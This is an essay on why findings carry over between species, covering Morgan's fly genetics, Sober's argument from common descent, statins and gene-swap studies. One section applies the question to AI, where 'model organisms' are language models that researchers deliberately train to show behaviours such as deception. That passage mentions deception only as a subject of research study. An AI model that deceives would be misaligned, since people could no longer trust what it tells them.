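# Common descent and representational scope as reasons to expect shared mechanisms, in organisms and in AI models

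## Studying one system to learn about another

Biologists study a few species closely, which they call model organisms, and apply what they find to many others. They call a species the target when they draw a conclusion about it without studying it directly. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is among the oldest model organisms. Between 1910 and 1915, Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University used it to work out how parents pass genes to their offspring. The group assumed the answer also held for moths, pigeons, cats and flowering plants, without repeating the work in each.

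A gene is a stretch of DNA that offspring inherit from their parents and that usually carries the instructions for a protein. Morgan's group did not yet know what genes were made of and called them "factors". They knew that cells contain chromosomes, thread-like bodies that come in pairs, and that each egg or sperm receives one member of every pair. If genes sit on chromosomes, then genes on the same chromosome should tend to be inherited together, which geneticists call linkage. Morgan, Sturtevant and colleagues (1915) followed more than a hundred inherited characters of the fly, including white eyes, stunted wings and a dark body. They reported in *The Mechanism of Mendelian Heredity* that the characters fell into four groups, and that members of each group tended to be inherited together. Three of the groups were large and one was small, as are the fly's four pairs of chromosomes.

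Morgan and his colleagues had much less evidence for species other than the fly. They could name somewhat more than fifteen known to show linkage, including two moths, the pigeon, the cat, humans and the plant *Lychnis*, and several of these cases came from other laboratories. The evidence for the cat was a single coat-colour factor. They nonetheless took linkage in such distantly related species as a sign that it accompanies Mendelian inheritance everywhere. The philosophers Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, know of no text in which the group stated how widely its results applied, but they think it clear that Morgan and his students saw the fly as a guide to heredity in a very wide range of organisms, perhaps every sexually reproducing species.

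Studying one species to learn about others took time to become routine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), early fly geneticists mostly compared *D. melanogaster* with its close relatives, and the fly became a model for other species only with the rise of molecular biology from the 1950s. The term "model organism" spread in the 1990s, with the projects to sequence whole genomes. In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health drew up an official list of eight, including the mouse, the zebrafish, a roundworm and baker's yeast, and by 2007 the list had thirteen. A genetics textbook that Levy and Currie quote gives the working assumption behind such a list: biologists need not investigate the basic phenomena of genetics afresh in every species, because a few species share genetic mechanisms with all the others or with a large group of them.

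That assumption needs a justification. Nobody had bred cats on the scale that Morgan's group bred flies, so the group needed some other basis for a conclusion about cats. The historian of science Rheinberger (2004), in *Experimental Systems*, points out that biologists have no reason, before seeing the evidence, to expect any feature of living things to be general. They have to infer how widely a feature occurs from individual cases, and a model organism provides very few.

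### Sharing a trait and sharing a mechanism

Biologists who study one species to learn about another usually want to apply what they learn about a mechanism, the organised parts and activities that produce a trait or behaviour. Examples of traits are red eyes, a regular heartbeat, and a body that develops as male or female. Two species can produce the same trait in different ways, so a biologist can't tell from the trait alone whether they share a mechanism.

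Morgan's book contains a good example. In the fruit fly, females have two X chromosomes and males have an X and a Y. Morgan and colleagues noticed that an occasional fly with two X chromosomes and a Y was an ordinary female, so the Y could not be what makes a fly male. They concluded that the number of X chromosomes decides the sex, and then placed humans and cats in the "Drosophila type". This was reasonable, because colour blindness and haemophilia pass through human families in the same pattern as white eyes in families of flies, as expected if men, like male flies, have only one X.

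They were right about the pattern of inheritance, but wrong to infer from the fly what makes a human embryo male or female, and nobody discovered the error for more than forty years. *Shifting syndromes* (Griffiths, 2018) recounts that geneticists interpreted human chromosomes by analogy with the fly's, because human chromosomes are small, numerous and hard to prepare for the microscope. In 1959 two British teams reported people whose chromosomes did not fit the fly's pattern. Some men with Klinefelter's syndrome, a condition that includes small testes and infertility, had two X chromosomes and a Y (XXY). A woman with Turner syndrome, which includes short stature and limited sexual development, had a single X and no Y (XO). In flies, XXY produces a female and XO a male.

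| Sex chromosomes | Fruit fly | Human |
|---|---|---|
| XX | female | female |
| XY | male | male |
| XXY | female | male |
| XO | male | female |

Ordinary individuals fall only in the first two rows, where the fly and the human agree. Only the rare cases distinguish the two mechanisms. In most mammals a gene on the Y chromosome, *SRY*, starts the development of testes, whereas in the fruit fly the dose of the X chromosome determines sex. *The X chromosome of the German cockroach, Blattella germanica* (Meisel, Delclos and Wexler 2019) describes the likeness between flies and mammals as superficial, since neither the sex chromosomes nor the genes that start the process have a common origin. The older view was slow to change. *Recorded interviews with human and medical geneticists* (Harper 2016) reports that Paul Polani, who worked on Turner syndrome in London in the 1950s, had considerable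 trouble persuading colleagues that findings from such rare cases had consequences for human sex determination in general.

Biologists call a similarity between species homology if both inherited it from a common ancestor, and convergence (or homoplasy) if it arose independently in separate lineages whose common ancestor lacked it. The XX and XY arrangement of sex chromosomes in flies and mammals is an example of convergence.

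Convergent evolution can produce similar mechanisms as well as similar visible traits. Female German cockroaches have two X chromosomes and males have one X and no Y, so Meisel and colleagues suggest that the number of X chromosomes determines sex in the cockroach, as it does in the fruit fly. They think the two insects evolved this independently. If they are right, the insects share something close to a mechanism that neither inherited from their common ancestor. A biologist who finds a similarity between two species therefore has to establish separately whether it extends to the mechanism and whether the species inherited it.

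Orthologues are genes in two species that descend from a single gene in their last common ancestor. Finding an orthologue shows where a gene came from but not what it now does. The Australian sheep blowfly has a gene that raises the activity of the male's single X chromosome, and males without a working copy die while females survive. The fruit fly's orthologue, *Pof*, makes a protein that attaches mainly to the corresponding chromosome, which is no longer a sex chromosome in the fruit fly.

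### Evidence of similarity without a direct comparison

The most obvious way to find out whether a target has the same mechanism as a model organism is to examine the target. Molecular geneticists routinely do this by finding a DNA sequence in one species, searching for it in another and testing whether it has the same activity there. But Levy and Currie observe that the first species is then no longer a stand-in for the second, because researchers have only used it to get an idea of what to look for.

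Researchers often use a model organism because studying the target system directly is impossible or unethical. Aflatoxins, poisons that certain moulds produce, cause cancer in rats, but experiments on mice found no such effect. Researchers may not run the experiment on people. To choose between the rat and the mouse as a stand-in for humans, a toxicologist would want to know how the human body handles aflatoxins, which is much of what the animal experiments were meant to reveal.

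The philosopher Daniel Steel named this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* explains that researchers need to know that the model resembles the target in the causally relevant respects, but they seem unable to know this without already understanding the target. If they do understand it, they don't need the model.

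Avoiding the circle requires evidence of similarity that does not come from examining the mechanism in the target. One source is a cruder resemblance that is easier to observe. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used the unusually thick nerve fibre of a squid to work out that nerve cells fire through a rise and fall in the membrane's permeability, first to sodium and then to potassium. Other experiments had already shown that changing the concentrations of sodium and potassium had similar effects on excitable tissue from frogs, crustaceans, mammalian hearts and algae. Hodgkin and Huxley therefore suggested that the underlying mechanism might be the same in all of them. Levy and Currie call this circumstantial evidence.

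Common descent is the other source. Unlike circumstantial evidence, it can be established from fossils, anatomy or DNA sequences that have nothing to do with the mechanism in question. If the two species had a common ancestor with the mechanism, and both lines kept it, then the target has it too, even if nobody has examined it there. In Levy and Currie's account, shared ancestry takes the place of information about the similarities themselves. Descent also explains why the similarity should exist, since organisms copy their genes from generation to generation with few errors.

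Whether this breaks the circle depends on the two "ifs", and relatedness alone does not settle them. Rats and mice are equally close relatives of humans, because humans share the same last common ancestor with both. A family tree therefore gives no reason to prefer the rat to the mouse as a guide to how aflatoxins affect humans. It also does not determine how many other species a model organism can represent, which philosophers call its representational scope.

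### What a language model consists of

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have begun to make the same kind of inference, and some have borrowed biologists' vocabulary for it. In AI, a "model" is simply a trained program, whereas a "model organism" is an AI model that researchers study as a stand-in for other AI models. Often they have deliberately trained it to show some behaviour, such as deception. The 2026 post *On Model Organisms*, whose author was then working on AI alignment at Arcadia Impact, traces how the term was borrowed. It argues that findings in mice carry over to humans, to the extent that they do, because the two species evolved from a common ancestor and develop along similar pathways. This raises the question of what would make findings carry over from one AI model to another.

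Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which predict how a text continues. They process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's architecture is how many layers of computation it has, what operations each layer performs and how the layers connect. Nearly all current language models use some version of the transformer, an architecture whose layers contain attention heads, which let the model draw on earlier tokens when it processes the current one.

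What a model does depends on both its architecture and its weights, which the NTIA, a US government agency, describes as numerical parameters that help determine the model's output in response to an input. A large model has many billions of weights. Developers usually begin with random weights, and this starting point is called the initialization. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The model's internal mechanisms form as the weights change, rather than being written by hand, so researchers have to discover them afterwards, much as physiologists do with an animal's.

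The best-known mechanism of this sort is the induction circuit. Suppose a text mentions the moth *Abraxas grossulariata*, and the word *Abraxas* appears again some lines later. One attention head has recorded, for each word, which word came just before it. A second head, the induction head, uses that record to find the word that followed *Abraxas* earlier and raises the probability that the same word comes next. The distinction between trait and mechanism applies here too. If the moth's name appeared often in a model's pretraining data, the model could make the same prediction from memory, without an induction circuit, and its output would look the same.

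Developers can make new models from an existing one. In fine-tuning, they copy its weights and train them further on a smaller set of data, for example to make the model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models whose weights were copied in this way. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can have a different architecture and its own random initialization, so it may acquire much of the teacher's behaviour but none of its weights.

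In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) defines a particular model by its architecture, initial weights and training data. A fine-tuned model fits this definition if its parent's final weights count as its initial weights. The definition also makes it easier to say how two models are related, because they can share any of the three and differ in the rest. Two models may have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their random initial weights. Models from competing companies may have similar architectures and train on much of the same public internet data, but have no copied weights.

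Trott uses the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and whose internals researchers have studied many times since. If researchers find a circuit in GPT-2, they have examined only one model, with one set of weights. They would like to draw conclusions about language models they have not examined, including those they cannot examine because a company keeps the weights secret. What reason do they have to expect the same mechanism in another model?

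## How common descent supports an inference between species

The usual reason to expect different species to share a mechanism is common descent. Levy and Currie divide the inference into two steps. Biologists first examine one or more living relatives of the target species and infer what their common ancestor was like. They then infer that the target, which also descends from that ancestor, has kept the feature in question. A biologist who studies a mouse to learn about humans relies on both steps, even without mentioning an ancestor.

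Levy and Currie illustrate this with the colossal squid, *Mesonychoteuthis hamiltoni*, which weighs around half a ton and lives deep in the cold water around Antarctica. It has a reputation as a fast and ferocious hunter. Two marine biologists, Rosa and Seibel, doubted this. Fast hunters need a lot of energy, so Rosa and Seibel wanted to know the squid's metabolic rate, but they had no live animals to measure.

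Rosa and Seibel estimated the colossal squid's metabolism from measurements of smaller squid in the same family. In this family, oxygen use per gram of tissue falls with body size, in proportion to body mass raised to the power −0.19, so a squid ten times as heavy as another uses about 35% less oxygen per gram. Rosa and Seibel extended this relation to a 500 kg animal and corrected for the cold by assuming that metabolism halves with every 10 °C drop in temperature. They estimated that the animal needs about 45 kilocalories a day, which about 30 grams of prey would supply. National Geographic reported that, by their estimate, one 5 kg toothfish could feed it for 200 days. They concluded that the colossal squid drifts or lies in wait and catches whatever comes near.

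The squid family is supposed to have inherited a relation between body mass and metabolism, since the metabolic rate itself differs from one member to the next. Only this part of the argument depends on descent. Rosa and Seibel also compared their estimate with the needs of other large predators in the same ocean, but that comparison depends on how the animals live. They had no live colossal squid to check the estimate against, and it would be wrong if the squid's lineage had changed its metabolism after splitting from its smaller relatives.

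Biologists usually have to infer an ancestor's mechanisms from its living descendants, because fossils seldom show what those mechanisms were. Sober and Steel (2013) point out in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* that a fossil may come from an extinct cousin instead of an ancestor, and that molecules, physiology and behaviour typically do not fossilise.

### Why a trait in one species is evidence about another

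The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks correlation matters more than sample size when inferring from a single model organism to other species, so he is not persuaded by the objection that one species is a very small sample. In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, Sober (2000) asks the reader to imagine two urns of coloured balls. Someone who draws a thousand balls from one urn learns nothing about the other if their contents are independent, but even a single ball can be informative if the contents are correlated. Likewise, a conclusion about cats depends less on how many flies Morgan's group bred than on whether the traits of flies and cats are correlated at all.

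The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued that when two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. For two species, the common ancestor can be that cause. Sober names three conditions under which it makes a trait in one species evidence about the other:

- A descendant is more likely to have the trait if its ancestor had it than if its ancestor lacked it.
- No change is certain and none is impossible.
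- The two lineages evolve independently once they have split.

The first condition holds even if most descendants lost the trait, as long as the trait is even rarer among descendants of ancestors that lacked it. The third sometimes fails, for example in bacteria, which can pass genes directly from one lineage to another. Levy and Currie report that some microbiologists distrust generalisations from *Escherichia coli* for this reason.

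Sober is mainly interested in animal minds. People who cry out and pull away from something that is injuring them usually do so because they are in pain. Another species might do the same because of pain or because of some other internal mechanism. If humans and the other species inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor, the simplest history is that one mechanism evolved once and both kept it. Two different mechanisms would require at least two evolutionary changes. Biologists call a preference for the history with the fewest changes parsimony. Sober shows that under his three conditions this preference also has a basis in probability, because the human case raises the probability that the other species feels pain.

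Further evidence can remove the support that common descent gives to an inference from shared behaviour to a shared mechanism. Some ant species capture and exploit other ants, but this is no reason to infer that they have the motives of human slave-owners, because the behaviour evolved separately in ants and humans. The support also disappears if researchers find that two species produce the behaviour with different neural machinery. The mechanism must also be needed to explain the shared behaviour. For example, chimpanzees share many human behaviours that require only beliefs about the physical world, and these behaviours give no reason to infer that chimpanzees can also think about what others believe, as humans can.

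In the 1890s, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a more cautious rule that researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. Sober wrote in 2000 that Morgan's evolutionary argument for this rule did not work, but Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, reject the common view that it is fatally flawed. They trace the argument to Morgan's belief that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage.

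Sober's result establishes only that a trait in one species makes the same trait in its relative more probable, perhaps only slightly. He adds that close relatives are better guides than distant ones if the trait changes at the same rate in different branches of the tree, but may not be if the rates differ. A biologist needs to know the rate of change to judge how strongly a trait in one species supports an inference about its relative.

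### How quickly the trait changes

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a trait is either present or absent, and that it changes in both directions at the same rate, μ. Two species whose lineages split *t* million years ago have had 2*t* million years of separate evolution between them, during which the expected number of changes is 2μ*t*. Each change flips the trait, so the species match if the total number of changes is even. For changes that occur at random, the probability of this is

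½(1 + e^(−4μ*t*))

where e is about 2.718. The formula is a special case of a model in Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*. The probability starts at 1, when the lineages have only just split, and falls towards ½, the chance that two coin tosses agree.

The lineages of mice and humans split about 90 million years ago. If μ is 0.001 per million years, or one change per billion years on average, the two species match with a probability of about 0.85. If μ is 0.01, the probability is about 0.51, even though the species are just as closely related, and a biologist who has found the trait in the mouse can predict whether humans have it only slightly better than chance.

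| Rate of change per million years | Split 10 million years ago | Split 90 million years ago | Split 500 million years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Biologists can therefore infer little from relatedness until they know how quickly this kind of trait changes. A relative that split off 500 million years ago is a better guide to a trait that changes very slowly (0.91) than a relative that split off 10 million years ago is to a trait that changes quickly (0.84). The fruit fly could likewise be a good guide to linkage in cats but a poor guide to what makes a human embryo male.

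The rate of change also affects why two species match. At the slower of the two mouse–human rates, about 98% of matches occur because neither lineage changed, but at the faster rate only about a third do. In the rest, both lineages changed, or one changed and changed back, and the species agree by coincidence. Biologists who reconstruct family trees know this problem well. Velasco (2013), in *Philosophy and Phylogenetics*, explains that two lineages with many changes will share some by chance, which can make them look more closely related than they are.

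Biologists can estimate how quickly a mechanism changes in a species that nobody has examined by using similar traits in species they have already examined. Velasco notes that the number of an animal's limbs is a far better guide to its relatives than the number of its teeth, which is a better guide than the number of its hairs. Using other species avoids the extrapolator's circle, but it assumes that the mechanism changes about as quickly as others of its kind and that nothing unusual happened in the target's lineage.

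The model also assumes that a trait is present as often as it is absent, which is seldom true. In Sober and Steel's more general version, a species has the trait with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)e^(−2*rt*) if its relative has it, where *p* is the trait's long-run frequency and *r* measures how quickly the trait changes (2μ in the simple case). If nine in ten species have the trait, knowing that a relative has it raises the probability by at most 0.1. A biologist who predicts such a trait in a target will usually be right, but common descent adds little support to the prediction.

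Natural selection can weaken or strengthen an inference from one species to a relative. Darwin gave the example of whales and fish, whose similar shape is no evidence of close relationship because swimming favours that shape in any lineage. Sober and Steel find that selection towards a trait weakens the connection between similarity and ancestry, as Darwin thought. But selection can also keep a trait stable by removing individuals that depart from it, which slows change and makes a relative's trait more informative.

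### Whether basic mechanisms change slowly

Often nobody has measured how quickly a mechanism evolves, so biologists rely on a general argument. Levy and Currie consider it usually safe to assume that the more basic a mechanism is to an organism's physiology or development, the less likely evolution is to change it. The philosopher William Wimsatt called this generative entrenchment. Later-developing features depend on a basic mechanism, so a mutation that alters it tends to disrupt them all. Individuals with the mutation rarely survive or reproduce, and the old mechanism persists. A mutation is more likely to spread if nothing else depends on the mechanism it alters.

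The genetic code fits this argument very well. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the code determines which amino acid a cell adds for each group of three letters in a gene's message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* explains that this particular code does not seem necessary and that an enormous number of others would have been possible. But a mutation that changed the meaning of one group of letters would alter many proteins at once and would probably kill the organism. The biologist Jacques Monod called the code a "frozen accident". Biologists have worked out the code in only a small number of species and confidently apply it to the rest, although it has changed a few times, for example in mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy.

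Sex determination fits this argument less well. Flies and mammals start the process with unrelated genes, even though it acts early in the embryo and much of an animal's later anatomy depends on the result. If entrenchment preserved the whole process, very distant relatives should share the same mechanism. The difference would still be consistent with entrenchment if the later steps depend on receiving a signal, whatever its source, because a new gene could then take over the start of the process without disturbing what follows. If so, biologists need to know exactly what the later features depend on, not just that a process is early or important.

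The argument also needs a way to test whether a mechanism is basic without relying on how widely it is conserved. If biologists called a mechanism basic because they had found it in many species, they could not then explain its presence in those species by saying it is basic. They can avoid this circularity by disabling the mechanism in a model organism and seeing how much else goes wrong. But that experiment shows what depends on the mechanism in the model organism, and the target species may depend on it less. Entrenchment is a reason to expect a mechanism to change slowly when nobody has measured its rate of change, but a measurement should overrule that expectation.

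### What a second relative adds

Biologists can also improve the estimate by examining more species. Suppose a trait changes at the slower rate of 0.001 and the mouse has it, so the probability that humans have it is 0.85. Biologists then examine a second relative whose lineage split from the other two at about the same time, 90 million years ago, as the dog's roughly did. If this relative also has the trait, the probability for humans rises to 0.91. If it lacks the trait, the probability falls to 0.50, because the two observations cancel out. At the faster rate of 0.01, finding the trait in the second relative too raises the probability only from 0.51 to 0.53.

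The second relative adds little evidence if it is closely related to the first. If its lineage had split from the mouse's only 10 million years ago, its agreement would raise the probability only from 0.85 to 0.86, because the two species would share most of their ancestry and would probably agree anyway. Sober and Steel write that time destroys information about an ancestor, but that branching makes up for some of the loss because each new lineage carries separate traces of the ancestor. For a trait with two states that is equally likely to change in either direction, species that all branch directly from the ancestor preserve more of this information than the same number of species that share part of their later history.

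No number of such relatives can make the inference certain. Even if biologists knew that the ancestor of mice and humans had the trait, humans could have lost it in the following 90 million years. In the model, the probability that humans have the trait can't exceed 0.92 at the slower rate or 0.58 at the faster one. Examining more relatives strengthens the inference about the ancestor but doesn't shorten the time in which humans could have lost the trait. To shorten that time, biologists have to examine species that branched off the human lineage later, such as monkeys and apes.

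An outgroup, a species whose lineage split off before the common ancestor lived, can also indicate whether that ancestor had the trait. At the slower rate, with an outgroup that branched off 160 million years ago, the probability that humans have the trait is 0.90 if the outgroup and the mouse both have it, but 0.68 if only the mouse does. The second figure is lower because the mouse's lineage may have acquired the trait after it split from the human one. Comparison with outgroups can also show that two species acquired a feature separately. Bats and sparrows both have wings, but most other mammals do not, and neither do crocodiles, which are close relatives of birds. The most parsimonious history is that wings evolved twice, so how a sparrow's wing develops is a doubtful guide to how a bat's does.

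### Other grounds for extrapolation

Medical researchers rarely rely on descent alone. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, a paper from the University of Kent, compares it with three other strategies for applying results from animals to humans:

- **Enumerative induction:** researchers see the same result in many species and expect it in the next.
- **Comparative process tracing:** they compare the mechanisms of the model organism and the target at selected points. Daniel Steel proposed this as a way out of the extrapolator's circle. If every influence has to pass through one bottleneck in the mechanism, researchers need to compare only what comes after it.
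- **Robustness analysis:** they look for a result that recurs in species that differ from one another in relevant ways, so that no peculiarity of one species is likely to explain it.

The paper applies these strategies to the history of statins, drugs that lower blood cholesterol. The case for lowering cholesterol began with an experiment published in 1913, in which rabbits fed cholesterol developed thickened and hardened arteries. Other researchers repeated the result in several species, though rats and dogs were less susceptible. Nobody knew enough about the disease to compare its mechanism in rabbits and humans, so the argument for a human effect relied on the robustness of the result across species. Large studies of human populations came only later.

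In 1972 Akira Endo and colleagues at the Japanese company Sankyo isolated compactin, the first statin. It blocks an enzyme that cells need to make cholesterol, and it worked well in cultures of mammalian cells. But in living rats it had almost no effect on blood cholesterol, and Sankyo nearly abandoned it. Endo kept studying the drug and found that the rat's liver responds by making more of the enzyme, which cancels the drug's effect. He and his colleagues therefore expected compactin to work in species that do not compensate this way. It lowered cholesterol in dogs and monkeys, and statins now help prevent heart disease in humans.

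No one would have predicted this from a family tree, because rats are slightly closer relatives of humans than dogs are, yet the dog was the better guide to what the drug does. The dog was not a better guide in general, since it was among the species that resisted the effects of a high-cholesterol diet. By studying the mechanism, researchers discovered that the rat differed from the other species in how it regulates one enzyme.

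Common descent was a better guide to the enzyme itself. Baker's yeast is much more distantly related to humans than the rat is, but it has two counterparts of the human gene for the enzyme and makes ergosterol, a substance related to cholesterol, by a similar pathway. In 2013 Maciejak and colleagues tested four statins on yeast, including a strain that carried the human gene. The yeast cells responded by increasing the activity of many other genes, and experiments on human cells confirmed this. Yeast could show what else a statin might disturb inside a cell, but not whether the drug would help a patient, because yeast has no blood cholesterol to measure. The Kent paper accepts somewhat weaker evidence when researchers are looking for possible harm, because they have reason to be cautious.

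The paper concludes from cases like these that common descent best supports inferences about the components of a mechanism. It is a less reliable guide to a drug's effect on the whole body, because even if humans share the mechanism researchers studied, they may have another that cancels or changes the result. The paper calls this masking. In a 2006 trial, six volunteers received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells through a receptor called CD28. The part of the receptor outside the cell has the same sequence in humans and in the monkeys on which researchers had tested the drug. The volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that had been safe in the monkeys, and all six became dangerously ill. A later study suggested that the cells responsible for the reaction in humans have the receptor, while the equivalent cells in the monkeys do not.

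The paper's general thesis is that an extrapolation is more reliable the more directly researchers establish that the mechanisms are similar. The rat results support this, since only Endo's study of the mechanism explained why they should not count against the drug in humans. Critics such as the philosopher of medicine Jeremy Howick reply that bodies are too complicated for anyone to predict a treatment's effects from its mechanism. The paper agrees that knowing a mechanism is not enough by itself, and says researchers normally also need evidence that the treatment and the effect are correlated. But it considers the objection much weaker against claims about single components than against claims about whole patients.

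Direct evidence of this kind is better than an argument from descent, but it requires access to the target species. The argument from descent is most useful before researchers have that access, when they have to choose which animal to study or decide whether a first trial in humans is safe enough. Its reliability depends on how quickly the relevant genes, functions and mechanisms have changed, and biologists have measured that rate for some of them.

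## What evolution conserves, level by level

Biologists call a gene, function or mechanism conserved if separate lineages have kept it since their common ancestor. They need to specify which they mean, because evolution can keep one and change another. For example, humans and mice have both kept the gene *PRDM9*. Mice without a working copy are infertile, but *Insights from human NF-κB knockouts* (Pfisterer, Dreute and Schmitz, 2025) cites a healthy and fertile person who lacks one. A biologist who knows only that the gene is conserved cannot tell whether a species needs it.

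### Whether a human protein works in yeast

Biologists often assume that a newly found gene has the same function as its orthologue in a better-studied species. *From beer to breadboards* (2024), a review of yeast research, calls this the orthologue–function hypothesis. Researchers can test it by moving a gene from one species into another. In 1985 Kataoka and colleagues found that yeast without its *RAS* genes cannot germinate, and that a gene combining mammalian and yeast *RAS* sequences could make up for the loss.

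Aashiq Kachroo and colleagues tried such swaps on a much larger scale in 2015. They chose genes that baker's yeast needs to grow and that have exactly one orthologue in humans. They deleted or disabled each yeast gene, supplied the human one and checked whether the cells grew. They got clear results for 414 pairs of genes, and the human gene could replace the yeast gene in 176 of them (43%). Including swaps that other laboratories had already published raised the figure to 47%. Humans and yeast last shared an ancestor about a billion years ago.

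Sequence similarity only partly predicted whether a human gene could replace its yeast orthologue. On average, the two proteins have the same amino acid at 32% of positions. Pairs above 50% tended to be replaceable and pairs below 20% tended not to be, but most pairs fell between 20% and 50%, where the percentage was a poor predictor. The pathway or group of proteins the gene belonged to was a better one. In the cholesterol pathway that statins block, 17 of 19 human genes worked in yeast. None of the 13 genes tested from three large protein complexes did, including those from two complexes that help start DNA replication.

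This pattern is surprising if basic mechanisms change slowly, since few processes are more basic than copying DNA. Both species have kept the process, but its proteins have to fit one another, and they can change together until a protein from one species no longer fits with those of the other. The team found evidence of this in the proteasome, a barrel-shaped complex that breaks down unwanted proteins. Of 28 human parts, 21 worked in yeast, and most of those that failed were in one type of ring. Changing a single amino acid was enough to make one of the failed parts work.

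Growth is only a rough test of whether two proteins do the same job. The proteasome part rescued the yeast even after the researchers had disabled its protein-cutting site. Yeast can apparently grow as long as the part fits into the barrel and other parts do the cutting. The test also can't distinguish inheritance from convergence. In the cholesterol pathway, the human enzyme PMVK could replace a yeast enzyme that carries out the same reaction, although the two proteins are not homologous.

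A comparison of human and mouse genes gave less support to the hypothesis that orthologues have similar functions. Nehrt and colleagues (2011) compared orthologues with paralogues, which arise when a gene is duplicated, using experimental data on the functions of more than 8,900 genes. Paralogues often predicted a gene's function better than its orthologue did, especially when they came from the same species as the gene. But biologists do different experiments on mice and on human cells, which could make genes from the same species look more alike than they are.

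### What happens when an animal loses a gene

Even if a protein does the same job in two species, one of them may depend on it more. Biologists call a gene essential if an organism that lacks it dies before it can reproduce or is infertile. In 2008 Ben-Yang Liao and Jianzhi Zhang looked up what had happened when researchers deleted, in mice, 120 genes that are essential in humans. Of these, 22% were not essential in mice. Zhang had expected some differences but far fewer, according to the University of Michigan's account of the study.

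An unexpectedly large share of these genes make proteins for the vacuole, a compartment where cells break down waste and toxins. People who lack one of these proteins accumulate waste in their cells and often die of neurological disease. The same happens in mice, but frequently not until they are past reproductive age. The two species seem to have kept much the same mechanism but differ in how much of their lives passes before they can reproduce. Zhang concluded that researchers might need a primate to study such diseases.

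Liao and Zhang started from genes already known to be essential in humans. *From Mouse to Human*, a later study of essential genes, describes these as disease genes whose loss causes death before puberty. Liao and Zhang could therefore find genes that only humans need but none that only mice need. Pfisterer and colleagues studied genes that an animal can do without. They compiled 6,689 genes for which at least one person in several large sequencing studies appears to have no working copy, and compared them with genes that researchers have deleted in mice without killing the animals. Restricting both lists to genes with a single orthologue in the other species left 4,723 human genes and 4,913 mouse genes. Only 1,870 were on both lists, or 38% of the mouse genes.

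This figure probably exaggerates the difference between the species. A gene may be missing from the human list because people need it, or because nobody has yet sequenced a person who lacks it. The mouse data covered only 8,565 genes, so some of the human genes probably had no mouse result to compare with. Pfisterer and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to comparing laboratory experiments with natural variation in human populations.

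There is also evidence that genes essential in mice are usually important in humans. *From Mouse to Human* examined the human orthologues of 2,472 genes that are essential in mice. Their sequences have evolved more slowly than those of non-essential genes, and people today carry fewer variants in them that alter the proteins. Natural selection has evidently removed many harmful mutations from these genes in humans too. Finding that a gene is essential in mice is therefore good evidence that its human orthologue matters, though there may be exceptions.

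### Whether a human liver resembles a mouse liver

Liver and brain cells in the same animal contain the same genes but use them differently. Researchers compare tissues by sequencing their RNA to measure each gene's expression, which is the amount of RNA the tissue makes from that gene. If humans and mice have kept the regulation that distinguishes a liver from other organs, then gene expression in a human liver should be more similar to expression in a mouse liver than to expression in a human kidney.

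Most early studies found this, but in 2014 the Mouse ENCODE Consortium, a large project to catalogue the working parts of the mouse genome, reported the reverse. Its study, led by Shin Lin, compared 13 tissues from each species and found that samples tended to resemble other tissues from the same species more than the same tissue from the other species. If this was right, a mouse liver would be a doubtful guide to how a human liver regulates its genes.

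Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, traced the result to the way the consortium had sequenced its samples. They used the machine and run recorded in each raw data file to work out that the consortium had sequenced the samples in five batches, two with only human tissues, two with only mouse tissues and one with both. Expression measurements can differ slightly between batches for technical reasons, and here that would look like a difference between species. When Gilad and Mizrahi-Man corrected statistically for batch differences, the samples grouped mainly by tissue.

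They nevertheless called the consortium's conclusion "unwarranted, not wrong". Because batch and species overlapped almost completely in these data, correcting for batch also removed most of any real difference between humans and mice. The reanalysis showed that the experiment could not determine whether tissue or species matters more, and it relied on earlier studies for the view that tissue does.

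Sudmant, Alexis and Burge had better data for *Meta-analysis of RNA-seq expression data across species, tissues and studies* (2015), because Lin's group had since sequenced 12 of the original tissues again. They checked whether each sample's closest match was the same tissue in another species or a different tissue in the same species. The table gives the share of samples that matched by tissue. The ranges cover results from several similarity measures, and the last column includes only comparisons of mice with humans or macaques.

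| RNA data | All tissues in the study | Five tissues common to every study |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier studies | 79–98% | over 71% |
| ENCODE, original sequencing | 26–50% | over 50% |
| ENCODE, sequenced again | 41–67% | over 71% |

Resequencing the same samples changed the result considerably, so the technical problem was real. It does not explain everything, since fewer samples matched by tissue than in the earlier studies. Sudmant and colleagues attribute the rest to the choice of tissues. The five common tissues, brain, heart, liver, kidney and testis, differ greatly from one another. Lin's group had added several that are more alike, including two parts of the intestine. Expression in any tissue slowly diverges after two species split. Once it has diverged by more than the difference between two similar tissues, those tissues will group by species. With this rule, Sudmant and colleagues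 could use the tissues involved and the time since the species split to predict how samples would group.

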